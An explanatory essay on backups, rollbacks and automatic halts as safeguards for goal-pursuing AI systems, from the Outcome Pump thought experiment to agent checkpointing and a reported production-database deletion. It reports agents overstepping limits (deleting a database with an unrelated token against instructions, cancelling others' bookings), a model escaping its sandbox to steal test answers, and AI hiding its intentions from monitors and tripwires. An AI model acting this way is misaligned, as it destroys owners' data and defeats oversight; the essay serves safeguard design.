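# Backups and automatic halts for a wish-granting machine

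## Wish-granting machines and the two safeguards

A wish-granting machine takes an instruction about what to bring about and works out how to do it. The name comes from folklore, where genies and enchanted objects deliver exactly what the wisher asked for, and the wisher usually regrets it. Writers on automation have drawn the comparison since at least 1960, because a machine that finds its own way to reach a goal may find one that nobody wanted. Discussions of such machines often return to two safeguards. One is to save a copy of the earlier state so that someone can restore it. The other is to stop the machine automatically when its results begin to look wrong. Programmers routinely do both with ordinary software, but it is less clear how well either works when the machine is very good at finding ways to reach its goal.

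### The Outcome Pump

The best-known thought experiment about wish-granting machines is the Outcome Pump, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It is a pocket device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified result occurs. If a user connects its sensors to a coin, specifies heads and flips it, the coin will come up heads. The pump has no mind, and it breaks no physical law because it only selects among things that could have happened anyway. If the user asks for something too improbable, the time machine breaks down before producing it.

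Users often want as much as possible of something, rather than a yes or no. For this, the pump's "future function" gives each outcome its own probability of triggering a reset. If an outcome would ordinarily happen with probability p, and its reset probability is r, then a run ends in that outcome without a reset with probability p(1 − r). So the pump multiplies the ordinary odds between two outcomes by the ratio of their (1 − r) terms. If heads has a 99% reset probability and tails has 1%, the odds of a fair coin landing tails become 99 to 1. Yudkowsky's other example is a machine that dispenses money, where $10 has a reset probability of 99.999999% and $100 has one of 99.99999%. A $100 run avoids a reset one time in ten million and a $10 run one time in a hundred million, so the pump multiplies the odds of getting $100 rather than $10 by ten. The user doesn't need to know the largest payout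 available, since the pump makes it more likely regardless.

The user, in a wheelchair outside a burning building, wishes to get their elderly mother out. The pump cannot take a wish in English, so the user holds up a photograph of her, lets the pump's scanners match it to her whole body, and defines the future function by her distance from the building's centre. The farther away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. Then the gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body into the sky, away from the centre at high speed. This outcome scores very well on the user's measure, and better than if a firefighter had carried her to the pavement.

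An *optimiser* is anything that searches many possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on a given measure, and the pump is only an optimiser. A *wish-granting machine* is an optimiser that chooses how to bring about what someone asks for. The measure it pursues is called the *proxy* because it stands in for what the user wants, as distance here stands in for a living, unhurt mother. A *pathological outcome* is a result that scores well on the proxy but that the user would reject on seeing it in full. Seeing it in full matters because an instrument that recorded only her distance would have shown a success. If the pump had jammed and left her inside, that would have been an ordinary failure, because the result would also have scored low on the proxy.

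The *state* of a system is everything someone must record to put it back as it was. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the state at one moment, and a *rollback* returns the system to an earlier checkpoint. Some actions can't be undone, and the best available remedy is then a *compensating action*, a new action that makes up for the old one, as a refund does. To *halt* a machine is to stop it from acting further, whether or not anyone undoes what it has already done. To *abort* is to halt and also leave as little trace of the unfinished task as possible. The *abort condition* is the rule, written in advance, for when to stop the machine.

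In these terms the Outcome Pump is a peculiar case, because it already contains a perfect backup. Its checkpoint covers the whole world, and its rollback is complete and automatic. But even an unlimited power to restore the past is useless when the rule that triggers it does not distinguish a rescue from an explosion. The pump discards the runs in which the mother stays near the building and keeps the one in which she dies. The user has an Emergency Regret Button, but a flaming beam hits the user before they can press it.

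### Three kinds of genie

Yudkowsky sorts genies into three kinds: those a wisher can safely ask to do whatever the wisher should have asked for, those for which no wish is safe, and those without much power or intelligence. He puts the Outcome Pump in the second group. "Get my mother out of the building" sounds harmless only because a human listener would never consider blowing the building up. The user also wants her to survive with her health and peace of mind, preferably with the family dog alive too, and without a stranger dying in her place. If the user forbids an explosion, she falls from a second-storey window instead. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

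These kinds of genie differ in how much they need backups and halts. A genie that shares all of the wisher's judgement hardly needs them. A feeble genie does need them, but ordinary precautions will mostly suffice, since the user can foresee most of what it might try. The safeguards matter most for a powerful machine with a slightly wrong measure, which is also where it is hardest to be confident in them.

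The claim that "no wish is safe" may be too gloomy. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that some of a genie's mistakes matter much more than others. Suppose the genie must choose between a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death and a 201-year life with a 21% chance. If it guesses wrong, the wisher will barely mind. Turning the wisher into an immortal fungal colony would be a far worse mistake, and anybody could have told the genie to avoid it. I think this is a fair point, and it is the best hope for the automatic halt, because the worst outcomes may also be the easiest to recognise. But the halt needs a rule written in advance, and people may recognise a bad outcome on sight without being able to write a rule that will catch it.

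In a note from May 2024, Yudkowsky says the example is meant to show how much information human values contain, and is not about an AI. He denies ever arguing that a very intelligent machine would fail to understand those values. A machine might accurately predict its user's horror and still pursue distance.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), apply the old stories to AI agents. An *agent* here is an AI model that can use tools, for example to run commands or edit a database. They report that in April 2026 an agent ran into a problem during a routine task and, while trying to solve it, deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July an unreleased OpenAI model, given a hacking test in an isolated environment, escaped onto the internet and broke into another company to steal the answers. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by working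 out how to cancel other people's reservations. Schneier and Raghavan think current systems lack the skill of grasping all the unspoken caveats that make a request sensible. Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on that diagnosis. Someone building safeguards can leave the disagreement open, since the database is lost whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or understood them and pursued something else.

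### From Wiener to Bostrom

Nearly half a century before the Outcome Pump, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) raised the worries about how to word wishes for a machine and how to stop it in time. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with the problem of speed. He granted that people can in principle understand and criticise any machine they build, but argued that their criticism may come long after it is of any use, just as a driver may react only once the car has hit the wall.

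Wiener's more interesting point is that an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to use it. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work normally but the patient cannot stand because the brain no longer receives information about the body's position. With a fast enough machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and the owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

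Wiener also retells "The Monkey's Paw", the W. W. Jacobs story in which a talisman grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money after factory machinery kills his son. He wishes for his son back and gets a ghost at the door, then uses the last wish to send the ghost away. He tries to undo one wish with another through the same faulty machine, and the family is left with £200 and no son. Wiener advised being quite sure, before starting a machine we cannot interfere with, that its purpose is the one we really desire, but he did not propose a saved state or an automatic stop.

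Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, expected people to describe their intentions to large programs, which would then write the code. In his afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* (Minsky, 1984), he saw a danger in letting any servant, human or not, choose the means. The more methods the servant can choose from, the greater the risk of accidents, and we may not notice that it has misread our goals "perhaps until it is too late to turn back". Minsky also raised a difficulty that Wiener passed over. People like to believe that they know what they want and merely cannot express it, and he thought this was self-deception. He put it more bluntly in a later revision of the afterword: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." If so, even the user may not know part of what makes an outcome pathological until it happens.

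*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study for a benevolent AI, introduces saved states through a proposed "flight recorder". The recorder logs every outside input, with its timing to the nearest clock tick. If the hardware is deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same behaviour, and the programmers can reset the system's clocks, they can replay the log to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment.

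This recorder is meant for inspection and is not a backup in the present sense. Yudkowsky was worried that an AI might form a plan to hide its intentions, carry it out, and look normal from then on. A recorder would give investigators unlimited time to search for the original thought, so that nobody had to catch it before the AI concealed it. The concealment would have to defeat every analysis tool invented later as well as those of the day. He therefore wanted storage that the AI could write to once and never alter. Reconstructing a given moment takes as much computing as the AI used since the last snapshot, and verifying its whole history takes as much as it has used in its entire life. For projects without huge budgets, he recommended frequent snapshots and a source-control system, which he called common sense for any complex programming project. None of these measures would restore anything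 that the AI had destroyed outside its own hardware.

The same study describes an automatic halt, and this one does include a saved state. Yudkowsky imagined a primitive AI that improves itself about 1,000 times on an average day, for example by adding a rule of thumb or adjusting a parameter. If a counter reaches 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, the system pages the programmers and triggers a "save-and-shutdown". The system checks the count at every improvement because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour.

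Yudkowsky then refined the scheme in a way that addresses Wiener's complaint about speed. The counter would register only improvements that no programmer had yet approved, so the machine could run at any speed while people were watching and approving, but would stop if it got too far ahead of them. He also came to think an immediate shutdown was excessive. In the milder version, the AI stops improving itself when the count reaches 50,000 and shuts down only if the count still reaches 51,000. Almost every alarm would be false, with no runaway under way, but he thought it sensible to have the programmers present whenever the count climbed steeply.

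Yudkowsky names two gaps in the counter. It misses a machine whose improvements get better without becoming more numerous, and one that needs fewer than 50,000 improvements to become dangerous. The shutdown saves the AI as it is when the alarm sounds, after the suspicious burst of change, so the programmers need an earlier snapshot to get the earlier version back.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses automatic halts under the name of tripwires, mechanisms that detect an AI's attempt to break its limits and react to it. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes them as tests, hidden from the system, that trigger a shutdown when it oversteps a set limit. They can examine the system's behaviour, abilities or internal content. Designers might add a "honey pot", a temptation meant to get a badly behaved AI to reveal itself. Like the improvements counter,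 a tripwire monitors the machine, so the mother's fate would not set it off unless somebody had made her fate one of the boundaries. Even when a tripwire does shut the machine down, it does not restore anything.

Bostrom also discusses genies, by which he means AIs that carry out a high-level command and then wait for the next. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that such a machine could question its user before and during a task, provided it recognises when a situation is ambiguous. Bostrom suggests a preview, in which the genie describes what it will do before doing it, so that a rejected plan leaves nothing to clean up. But *Superintelligence 15*, a later instalment of the guide, argues that the future is large and a description of it must be short, so the genie has to choose what to mention. If it is wrong about its user's values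 and does not know where, it will not know which details to include. Previews therefore help mainly when the genie suspects that something might be objectionable but is unsure.

### Why each safeguard needs the other

A halt does not undo damage already done. If Wiener's factory had an automatic stop that tripped when the warehouse was full, the owner would be spared the next six months of bottles but would still have a full warehouse and the bills for the glass. Changing an AI's algorithms has the same limit, since it improves later decisions but leaves the regretted one in place unless somebody has kept a way to reverse it. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who was relaxed about the problem because he expected creators who regretted an AI's decision to change its algorithms.

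A backup with no alarm is hardly better. Suppose a firm copies its database every night and keeps the last thirty copies. An agent begins to corrupt the records, and nobody notices for six weeks. By then every copy contains the corruption, even though the backup system has worked as designed.

Whoever notices the problem also has to stop the machine before restoring anything, and change the wish before starting it again. If they restore yesterday's state while the optimiser is still running with the same proxy and the same tools, it is likely to take the same route again. If the machine is deterministic, as the flight recorder requires, the same inputs would reproduce the same behaviour tick for tick.

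The halt may also have to protect the backups. In Schneier and Raghavan's April case, the company lost its backups during the agent's routine task. Stopping the agent before it reached them would have left the company something to restore, as would keeping copies on the kind of write-once storage that Yudkowsky wanted for his flight recorder.

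## What a way back is worth

Backups take up storage, automatic halts interrupt useful work, and somebody has to maintain both. Whether they are worth the trouble depends mostly on how much of the machine's damage the owner can reverse.

### The expected-loss formula

Suppose that in any given month a machine has a probability p of producing a pathological outcome, which costs its owner L. Without safeguards, the expected loss (the average over many such months) is p·L. With safeguards, the owner has a chance d of noticing in time, and can then restore a share r of the loss. On average they recover d·r·L from each bad outcome, so the expected monthly cost becomes

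p·L·(1 − d·r) + C + F

where C is the cost of running the safeguards and F is the cost of false alarms.

If p = 1%, L = $1 million, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the expected loss without safeguards is $10,000 a month. Safeguards reduce it to $10,000 × (1 − 0.72), or $2,800, before their own costs. They are therefore worth having if C and F total less than $7,200 a month. If storage and upkeep cost $1,500 a month, and the machine stops needlessly twice a month at $1,000 a time, the owner is $3,700 a month better off.

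Because d and r are multiplied, good backups help little when the alarm is poor. If the owner notices only one bad outcome in five, the expected loss with the same backups is $8,200. Making the backups perfect would reduce that loss by only $200, while doubling the chance of noticing would reduce it by $1,800.

If r = 0, the expected loss returns to $10,000 however good the alarm is, and the owner still pays for the safeguards. A backup of a customer database cannot retrieve records that the machine has already emailed to strangers. A halt can still help if the harm takes time. The formula omits this benefit because it is based on the assumption that the whole loss has happened by the time anyone notices. If half the loss is still to come, a prompt halt prevents that half. With d = 0.8, the expected loss then falls to $6,000, even though the owner restores nothing.

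An owner who averages r over incidents can easily overestimate it. Suppose half of the bad outcomes cost $100,000 and are fully reversible, and the other half cost $1.9 million and are not reversible at all. The average loss is $1 million and the average r is 0.5, so the formula gives $6,000. Calculated separately, the reversible outcomes contribute $100 and the irreversible ones $9,500, so the backups save $400 a month rather than the $4,000 the owner calculated from the averages. Since the worst outcomes are often the hardest to reverse, it is safer to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm.

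### The irreversibility effect

The formula counts only what the safeguards save when the machine goes wrong. But a way back can be valuable even when the machine does exactly what its user asked, because the user may later learn something that changes their mind.

Economists worked out the value of being able to reverse a decision in the 1970s, while thinking about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, began by objecting that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain quantities as known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often. The *irreversibility effect* is a good decision-maker's tendency to hold off on an irreversible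 step when useful information is still to come.

Suppose an agent tidying a company's servers asks permission to delete an old archive that costs $10,000 a year to keep. There is a 30% chance that a court case will make the archive worth $50,000 next year. Otherwise it will be worth nothing, and the company will know which by the start of that year. Deleting the archive now would save $20,000 over this year and next. Committing now to keep it for both years would bring in an expected $15,000 (0.3 × $50,000), so on these averages the company should delete it.

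But the company could keep the archive this year and decide next year. If the case goes ahead, it keeps the archive and gains $50,000. If not, it deletes the archive and saves $10,000. The expected value is 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.7 × $10,000 = $22,000, which is better than deleting now. The simple average leaves out the value of waiting because it is calculated as if the company had to choose before knowing whether the case would go ahead.

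The general result, as Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out, is that the average of the best choices is never lower than the best choice on the averages:

E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

For a company that still has the archive at the end of the first year, the left side is $22,000 and the right side is $15,000. The $7,000 difference is the value of the information to a company that can still act on it. This calculation doesn't assume that the company dislikes risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to using the idea in cost-benefit analysis, recommends a stricter measure, the gain over the best decision the company could have committed to today. In this example, that gain is $2,000. If no news were coming, the gain would be zero and the company should delete the archive at once.

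A backup does better than waiting. Suppose the company can copy the archive to tape for $1,000. It can then let the agent delete the original today, save this year's $10,000, and restore the archive next year if the case goes ahead. After paying for the tape, it can expect $31,000, which is $11,000 more than if it deleted the archive without a copy. The agent made no mistake, so p is zero and the expected-loss formula would give the copy a value of zero.

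Arrow, Fisher and Henry established the effect for all-or-nothing choices like this one. It is less certain when people choose how much to commit, and some economists have argued that it often fails there. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the true exceptions are rather special and probably don't matter much in practice. Even where the effect holds, it may be too small to bother with. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. The same is probably true of many backups, so an owner who has only guessed at r should investigate r first.

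Waiting may also close off choices. In the OECD's example, a government that postpones action on climate change avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet keeps warming. The user of the Outcome Pump has much less time. If they halt the pump to think about the wording of their wish, their mother may die in the fire.

### Riskier behaviour when undo exists

So far p has been fixed, but users may let a machine do riskier things because they know they can undo the results, which is called *risk compensation*. In the first example, p could rise from 1% to almost 3.6% before the expected loss climbed back to $10,000. That margin is comfortable only if the user is right about r. If they can restore only 30% of a loss, instead of the 90% they assumed, the safeguards stop helping once p passes about 1.3%. If the harm is irreversible, there is no margin for p to rise.

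The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known. He argued in 1975 that American car-safety standards had failed to reduce deaths overall because drivers offset the extra safety by driving more aggressively. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on whether HIV-prevention drugs encourage risky sex, later work proved his results wrong.

Researchers have studied bicycle helmets in particular detail. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, found 23 relevant studies. Eighteen did not support risk compensation, three were mixed, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. Only three of the 23 used the most direct test, which is to measure the same cyclists without a helmet and then with one, and none of those three supported the hypothesis.

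In one supporting study, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet could not protect them from those risks. If that result is right, safety equipment might make people bolder even about risks it doesn't reduce. Given the results of the other helmet studies, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this one.

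The evidence from face masks is less reassuring. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data to compare Americans' movements before and after local mask orders. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. It was unclear whether transmission rose or fell as a result. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of the distance people keep from each other, also found compensation, but called it "at best partial".

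An undo button may tempt people to take risks more than a helmet does. A cyclist in a helmet still has good reasons not to fall off, but someone who believes their backup is complete may expect to fix any accident in ten minutes. A company that can restore its files might still sensibly give an agent more freedom, accepting more accidents in order to get more work done. The danger is that it extends the same freedom to actions the backup doesn't cover, such as sending emails. Permission for each action should therefore depend on whether the owner can reverse it.

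### The climb to Armageddon

L might not stay fixed either. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), argue that a safeguard can do harm by postponing the first failure until the system is more powerful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. It would be kinder to refuse, since she will then break a few bones and not her neck. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

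1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected level of power at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Even with good backups, safeguards could leave the owner worse off, as the earlier figures show. Suppose a failure today would cost $1 million, and the damage doubles each year as the system improves. If the safeguards postpone the failure by two years, it will do $4 million of damage. The owner can expect to recover 72% of that and lose the other $1.12 million, more than the failure would have cost today without any safeguards.

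The argument applies to fewer cases than this example suggests. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, and they object to ordinary mitigation only when it encourages people to build more powerful systems faster. The argument applies only weakly to a company that runs the same agent year after year, because the agent gains no power between accidents. It applies better to a developer who treats each year without an accident as permission to build a more powerful system.

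An optimist will reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a programmer or a physical switch. They add that safety requires precision while destruction does not, so the last few improvements are the hardest. Even if safety usually stays ahead, one lapse could be disastrous. These points make some failure likely in the long run. But Cappelen and colleagues treat delay only as time for the system to grow. People can also learn during that time, and the irreversibility effect gives it value.

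Backups address the second premise by reducing the harm done when something goes wrong. The philosophers reply that damage is much easier to cause than to reverse, just as it is easier to make a ripple in a pond than to cancel it, and that nothing will bring back the dead. In the formula, this means that r falls towards zero as L rises. I can't see a good answer to this objection for the worst outcomes.

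They also argue that mitigation could do harm merely by making the time of failure less predictable. If damage doubles every year from $1 million, a failure in year three costs $8 million. If the failure is equally likely to come in year one or year five, the average date is the same, but the expected cost is $17 million. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives no particular reason to think that backups spread failures out this way.

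Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock may be a good idea even though they help the climber go higher and so fall from further up, because she can also grab them as she falls. A saved state combined with an automatic halt seems more like a handle than like chalk. Some halts even stop the climb. In a discussion of the paper's abstract on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the main safety measure under debate was pausing, which the paper seemed to have overlooked. Neither a pause in AI development nor Yudkowsky's improvements counter, which stops a machine because it is gaining ability too fast, helps anybody climb.

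Another reply is that minimising the damage from the first failure is the wrong goal. In an example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times deadlier, but anyone would still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but point out that the later attacks in the example are certain, while an AI catastrophe is not, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent a later one.

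The best case for backups is that they let people learn from failures they can recover from. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that work on preventing minor accidents offers insight into preventing catastrophic ones. They also explain why people might not learn from minor accidents. Companies could dismiss one as a technical glitch, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning will save the climber, because the argument against chalk applies again to every climb and institutions may learn too slowly to keep up.

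The value of a backup depends largely on what the owner does after restoring the system. If they find out why the machine failed and fix it before running it again, they have learned from the failure with little harm done. If they restore the files and carry on, the backup has let them keep running a machine with the same fault. They may also have destroyed the evidence, since a rollback that covers the machine's logs will erase the record of what it did.

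## Saving the state: what to copy, how often and where to keep it

### What to copy

An agent that goes wrong leaves damage in both its files and its *context*, the running text of instructions, earlier output and tool results that the model uses to produce its next step. Suppose an agent decides that a folder is rubbish and deletes it. If someone restores only the folder, the agent may well delete it again, because its context still contains the conclusion that the folder is rubbish.

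*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each checkpoint pairs the context at one moment with the files in the agent's workspace, the folder where it works. Whenever the model produces output or uses a tool, the system writes a log entry and saves the workspace with git, the standard version-control program, in a repository outside the workspace.

The agent decides when to go back. One tool lists up to 80 earlier checkpoints, with a summary of what the model wrote at each, which tools it then used and which files changed. With a second tool, the agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note for the next session. The system then ends the current session, restores changed and deleted files, and removes any that did not exist at the checkpoint. The new session starts with the old context plus the note. The system reads the steps before the checkpoint from its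 log instead of running them again, so it doesn't resend any emails sent in those steps.

The note helps prevent the agent from repeating its mistake. Zhuang and colleagues set most of their models to choose the likeliest next word every time, so an agent that returned to an old context with no new information would probably fail in the same way. But some notes become false after a rollback, such as "the library is installed" when the agent has gone back to a point before it installed the library. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this by keeping lessons about how the environment behaves and leaving out claims about its current state. In their system, the agent can request a rollback, but a reviewing model decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also checks the agent's progress at intervals in case the agent has missed a problem. If the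 reviewer approves a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to save as much good work as possible. The system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods that Yu and colleagues compared it with.

To test AgentRewind, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks. Each task has a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements, which a program checks in order whenever the agent submits its work. The agent learns only the first requirement it failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row. Many tasks involve steps that are hard to reverse. In one, the agent must remove leaked passwords from a code repository and recover coworkers' lost work. If it purges the passwords first, it permanently destroys the lost work.

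The four strategies differ mainly in what happens after a failed submission. The figures are the average share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller version completed over three runs.

| Strategy | What the agent does | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with Experiences | Starts again from scratch, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
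| Safety Review | Carries on, but a second model blocks actions it judges unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | Can return to any listed checkpoint, with a note | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows why returning to an intermediate checkpoint can be better than carrying on or starting again. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then catalogue a set of files without altering them. Six of the files were deliberately malformed, and it overwrote all six by running the cataloguing program with the wrong setting. When it carried on, it made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. When it started from scratch, it got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and it did not finish the task in 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, it went back to just before the cataloguing step, kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

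AgentRewind's lead was modest on short tasks and much larger on longer ones. The evidence that it beats restarting is weaker than the evidence that it beats carrying on, because with the smaller model AgentRewind and restarting did not differ significantly in the number of tasks completed. But restarting was also less dependable. It did worse than carrying on (70.8% against 78.7%) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 tasks, while AgentRewind reached 83.1%.

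A partial restore can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the files but not the context, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% to 65.9%. Without the note, it fell to 51.2%. When they restored the context but not the files, it fell to 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for an agent that never restores anything. Restoring only the context leaves the agent with a description of files that have since changed.

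These results show how much a restore helps once someone has noticed a problem. In MettleBench the checking program detects problems, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks. A pathological outcome is harder to detect because it scores well on whatever the machine is pursuing. If the checks were the faulty proxy, the agent would pass them and have no reason to go back. Safety Review's poor results are weak evidence against automatic blocking in general, since the monitor was a small model and the system blocked an action whenever the monitor's reply was unreadable.

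AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder. It cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service, and copying more files would not change that. Even inside the folder, it leaves passwords and configuration secrets as the agent left them, deletes caches without restoring them, and loses empty folders and most file permissions. If the workspace is itself a git repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the repository's history, although it does restore repositories in subfolders. An owner should list the gaps in any backup, because restoring some things and not others will leave the system in a state it was never in before.

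### How often to copy, and how long to keep the copies

Engineers who run long computations on machines that sometimes crash have a standard way to decide how often to save a copy, called the Young–Daly interval. It balances the time spent making copies against the work lost since the last copy when the machine crashes. John Young published it in 1974 and John Daly refined it in 2006.

Suppose a checkpoint takes time C to make, failures are an average time M apart, and the owner makes a checkpoint every T. Copying takes up a share C/T of the machine's time. A crash comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once in every M. The share of time lost is therefore about

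C/T + T/(2M)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2·C·M)

If a checkpoint takes one minute and the machine fails every eight hours, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 480), or about 31 minutes, and the owner loses about 6.5% of the machine's time. The formula works best when a checkpoint takes much less time than the average time between failures.

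Nobody knows M exactly for a new agent, but the estimate can be rough. An owner who thinks failures are four times rarer than they are will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, and lose 8.1% of running time instead of 6.5%. The time each copy takes matters just as much as the failure rate. If a checkpoint takes one second, the best interval in the same example falls to four minutes. When copying is this quick, it makes more sense to copy before each risky action than at fixed intervals, because an agent does its damage by acting. AgentRewind saves the workspace at every step for much the same reason.

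The Young–Daly formula assumes that the owner notices the failure at once. That is reasonable for a crash, since the machine stops, and the latest checkpoint is usually good. A machine with a pathological outcome keeps running and may look healthy, while every new checkpoint includes the damage. If the owner takes time D to notice, and then has to discard everything since the damage began, the share of time lost becomes about

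C/T + (T/2 + D)/M

The best T is the same as before, because D does not depend on how often the owner copies, but the loss may be far greater. If the damage in the earlier example goes unnoticed for two hours, the owner loses another 25% of the machine's time. Halving that delay would save 12.5 percentage points, while continuous copying that took no time would save at most the original 6.5. So once copies are reasonably frequent, the owner gains more by noticing damage sooner than by copying more often.

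The delay in noticing damage, D, also determines how long to keep the copies. With an interval of T between copies, the newest clean copy may be up to T older than the damage, so the owner must keep copies for at least D + T. The firm in the first section copied its database nightly and took six weeks to notice the corruption, so it needed 43 days of copies but had only 30.

Since D varies, the owner has to choose how much risk to accept. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each day that somebody notices the damage. The average delay is then ten days. If the owner keeps thirty days of copies, three times the average, there is still a 4% chance (0.9 to the power of 30) that nobody notices the damage in time. Reducing that to 1% takes 44 days of copies. Real delays can be longer, because some records go unread until the annual accounts are due.

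Keeping every copy for that long would be expensive, so most owners thin out the older ones. Keeping hourly copies for two days, nightly copies for two months and monthly copies for two years takes about 132 copies, compared with more than 17,000 if hourly copies are kept for the full two years. Thinning leaves fewer points to restore from, so an owner who finds three-month-old damage may have to go back to a copy made a month before it began, and lose that month's good work as well.

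### Where to keep the copies

A backup is not safe if the machine can find a credential that lets it delete the backup. The April 2026 deletion that Schneier and Raghavan describe is an example, although it ended better than their summary suggests. The data belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a long account, the next day, before he knew whether he would get the data back. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives the version of Railway, which hosted the data.

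The two accounts agree on the outline. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the service, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token on the user's machine, in a file that Crane says was unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

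Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane says he created it to add and remove web domains, and that Railway never warned him it could also delete data. He says every Railway token has full control. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one was the widest kind, with access to the whole account. But he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path led to a token with more access than the job needed. Either way, PocketOS had a token on disk that could delete its live data, and did not know it.

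Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts of the backups also differ. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The most recent copy he could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers reconstruct later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says the delete command only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups.

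The company did get its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restore took 30 minutes after they made contact. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that it took two days. Both can be true if Mallett counts from the deletion. It is harder to tell when Cooper first knew, because Crane later said that Cooper acted as soon as he found out, but Crane's original post describes Cooper replying on X soon after the deletion. Either way, the technical work was a small part of the wait, and for most of the two days a working backup existed but Crane did not know whether he could have it.

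Crane says that the agent at PocketOS sent a destructive command even though its instructions forbade such commands unless the user asked for them. The offsite copies survived because no command available to the agent could erase them. An owner should work out what the machine could delete with every password and token it might find, including those nobody meant it to use. In a common arrangement, the backup service logs in to the machine and copies its files, so the machine holds no credential for the backup. Only a separate account that the machine cannot reach should be able to delete old copies. AgentRewind's repository is outside the workspace, which protects it from ordinary accidents there. But an agent that can run any command on the same computer may still be able to reach it unless the owner restricts the agent's permissions.

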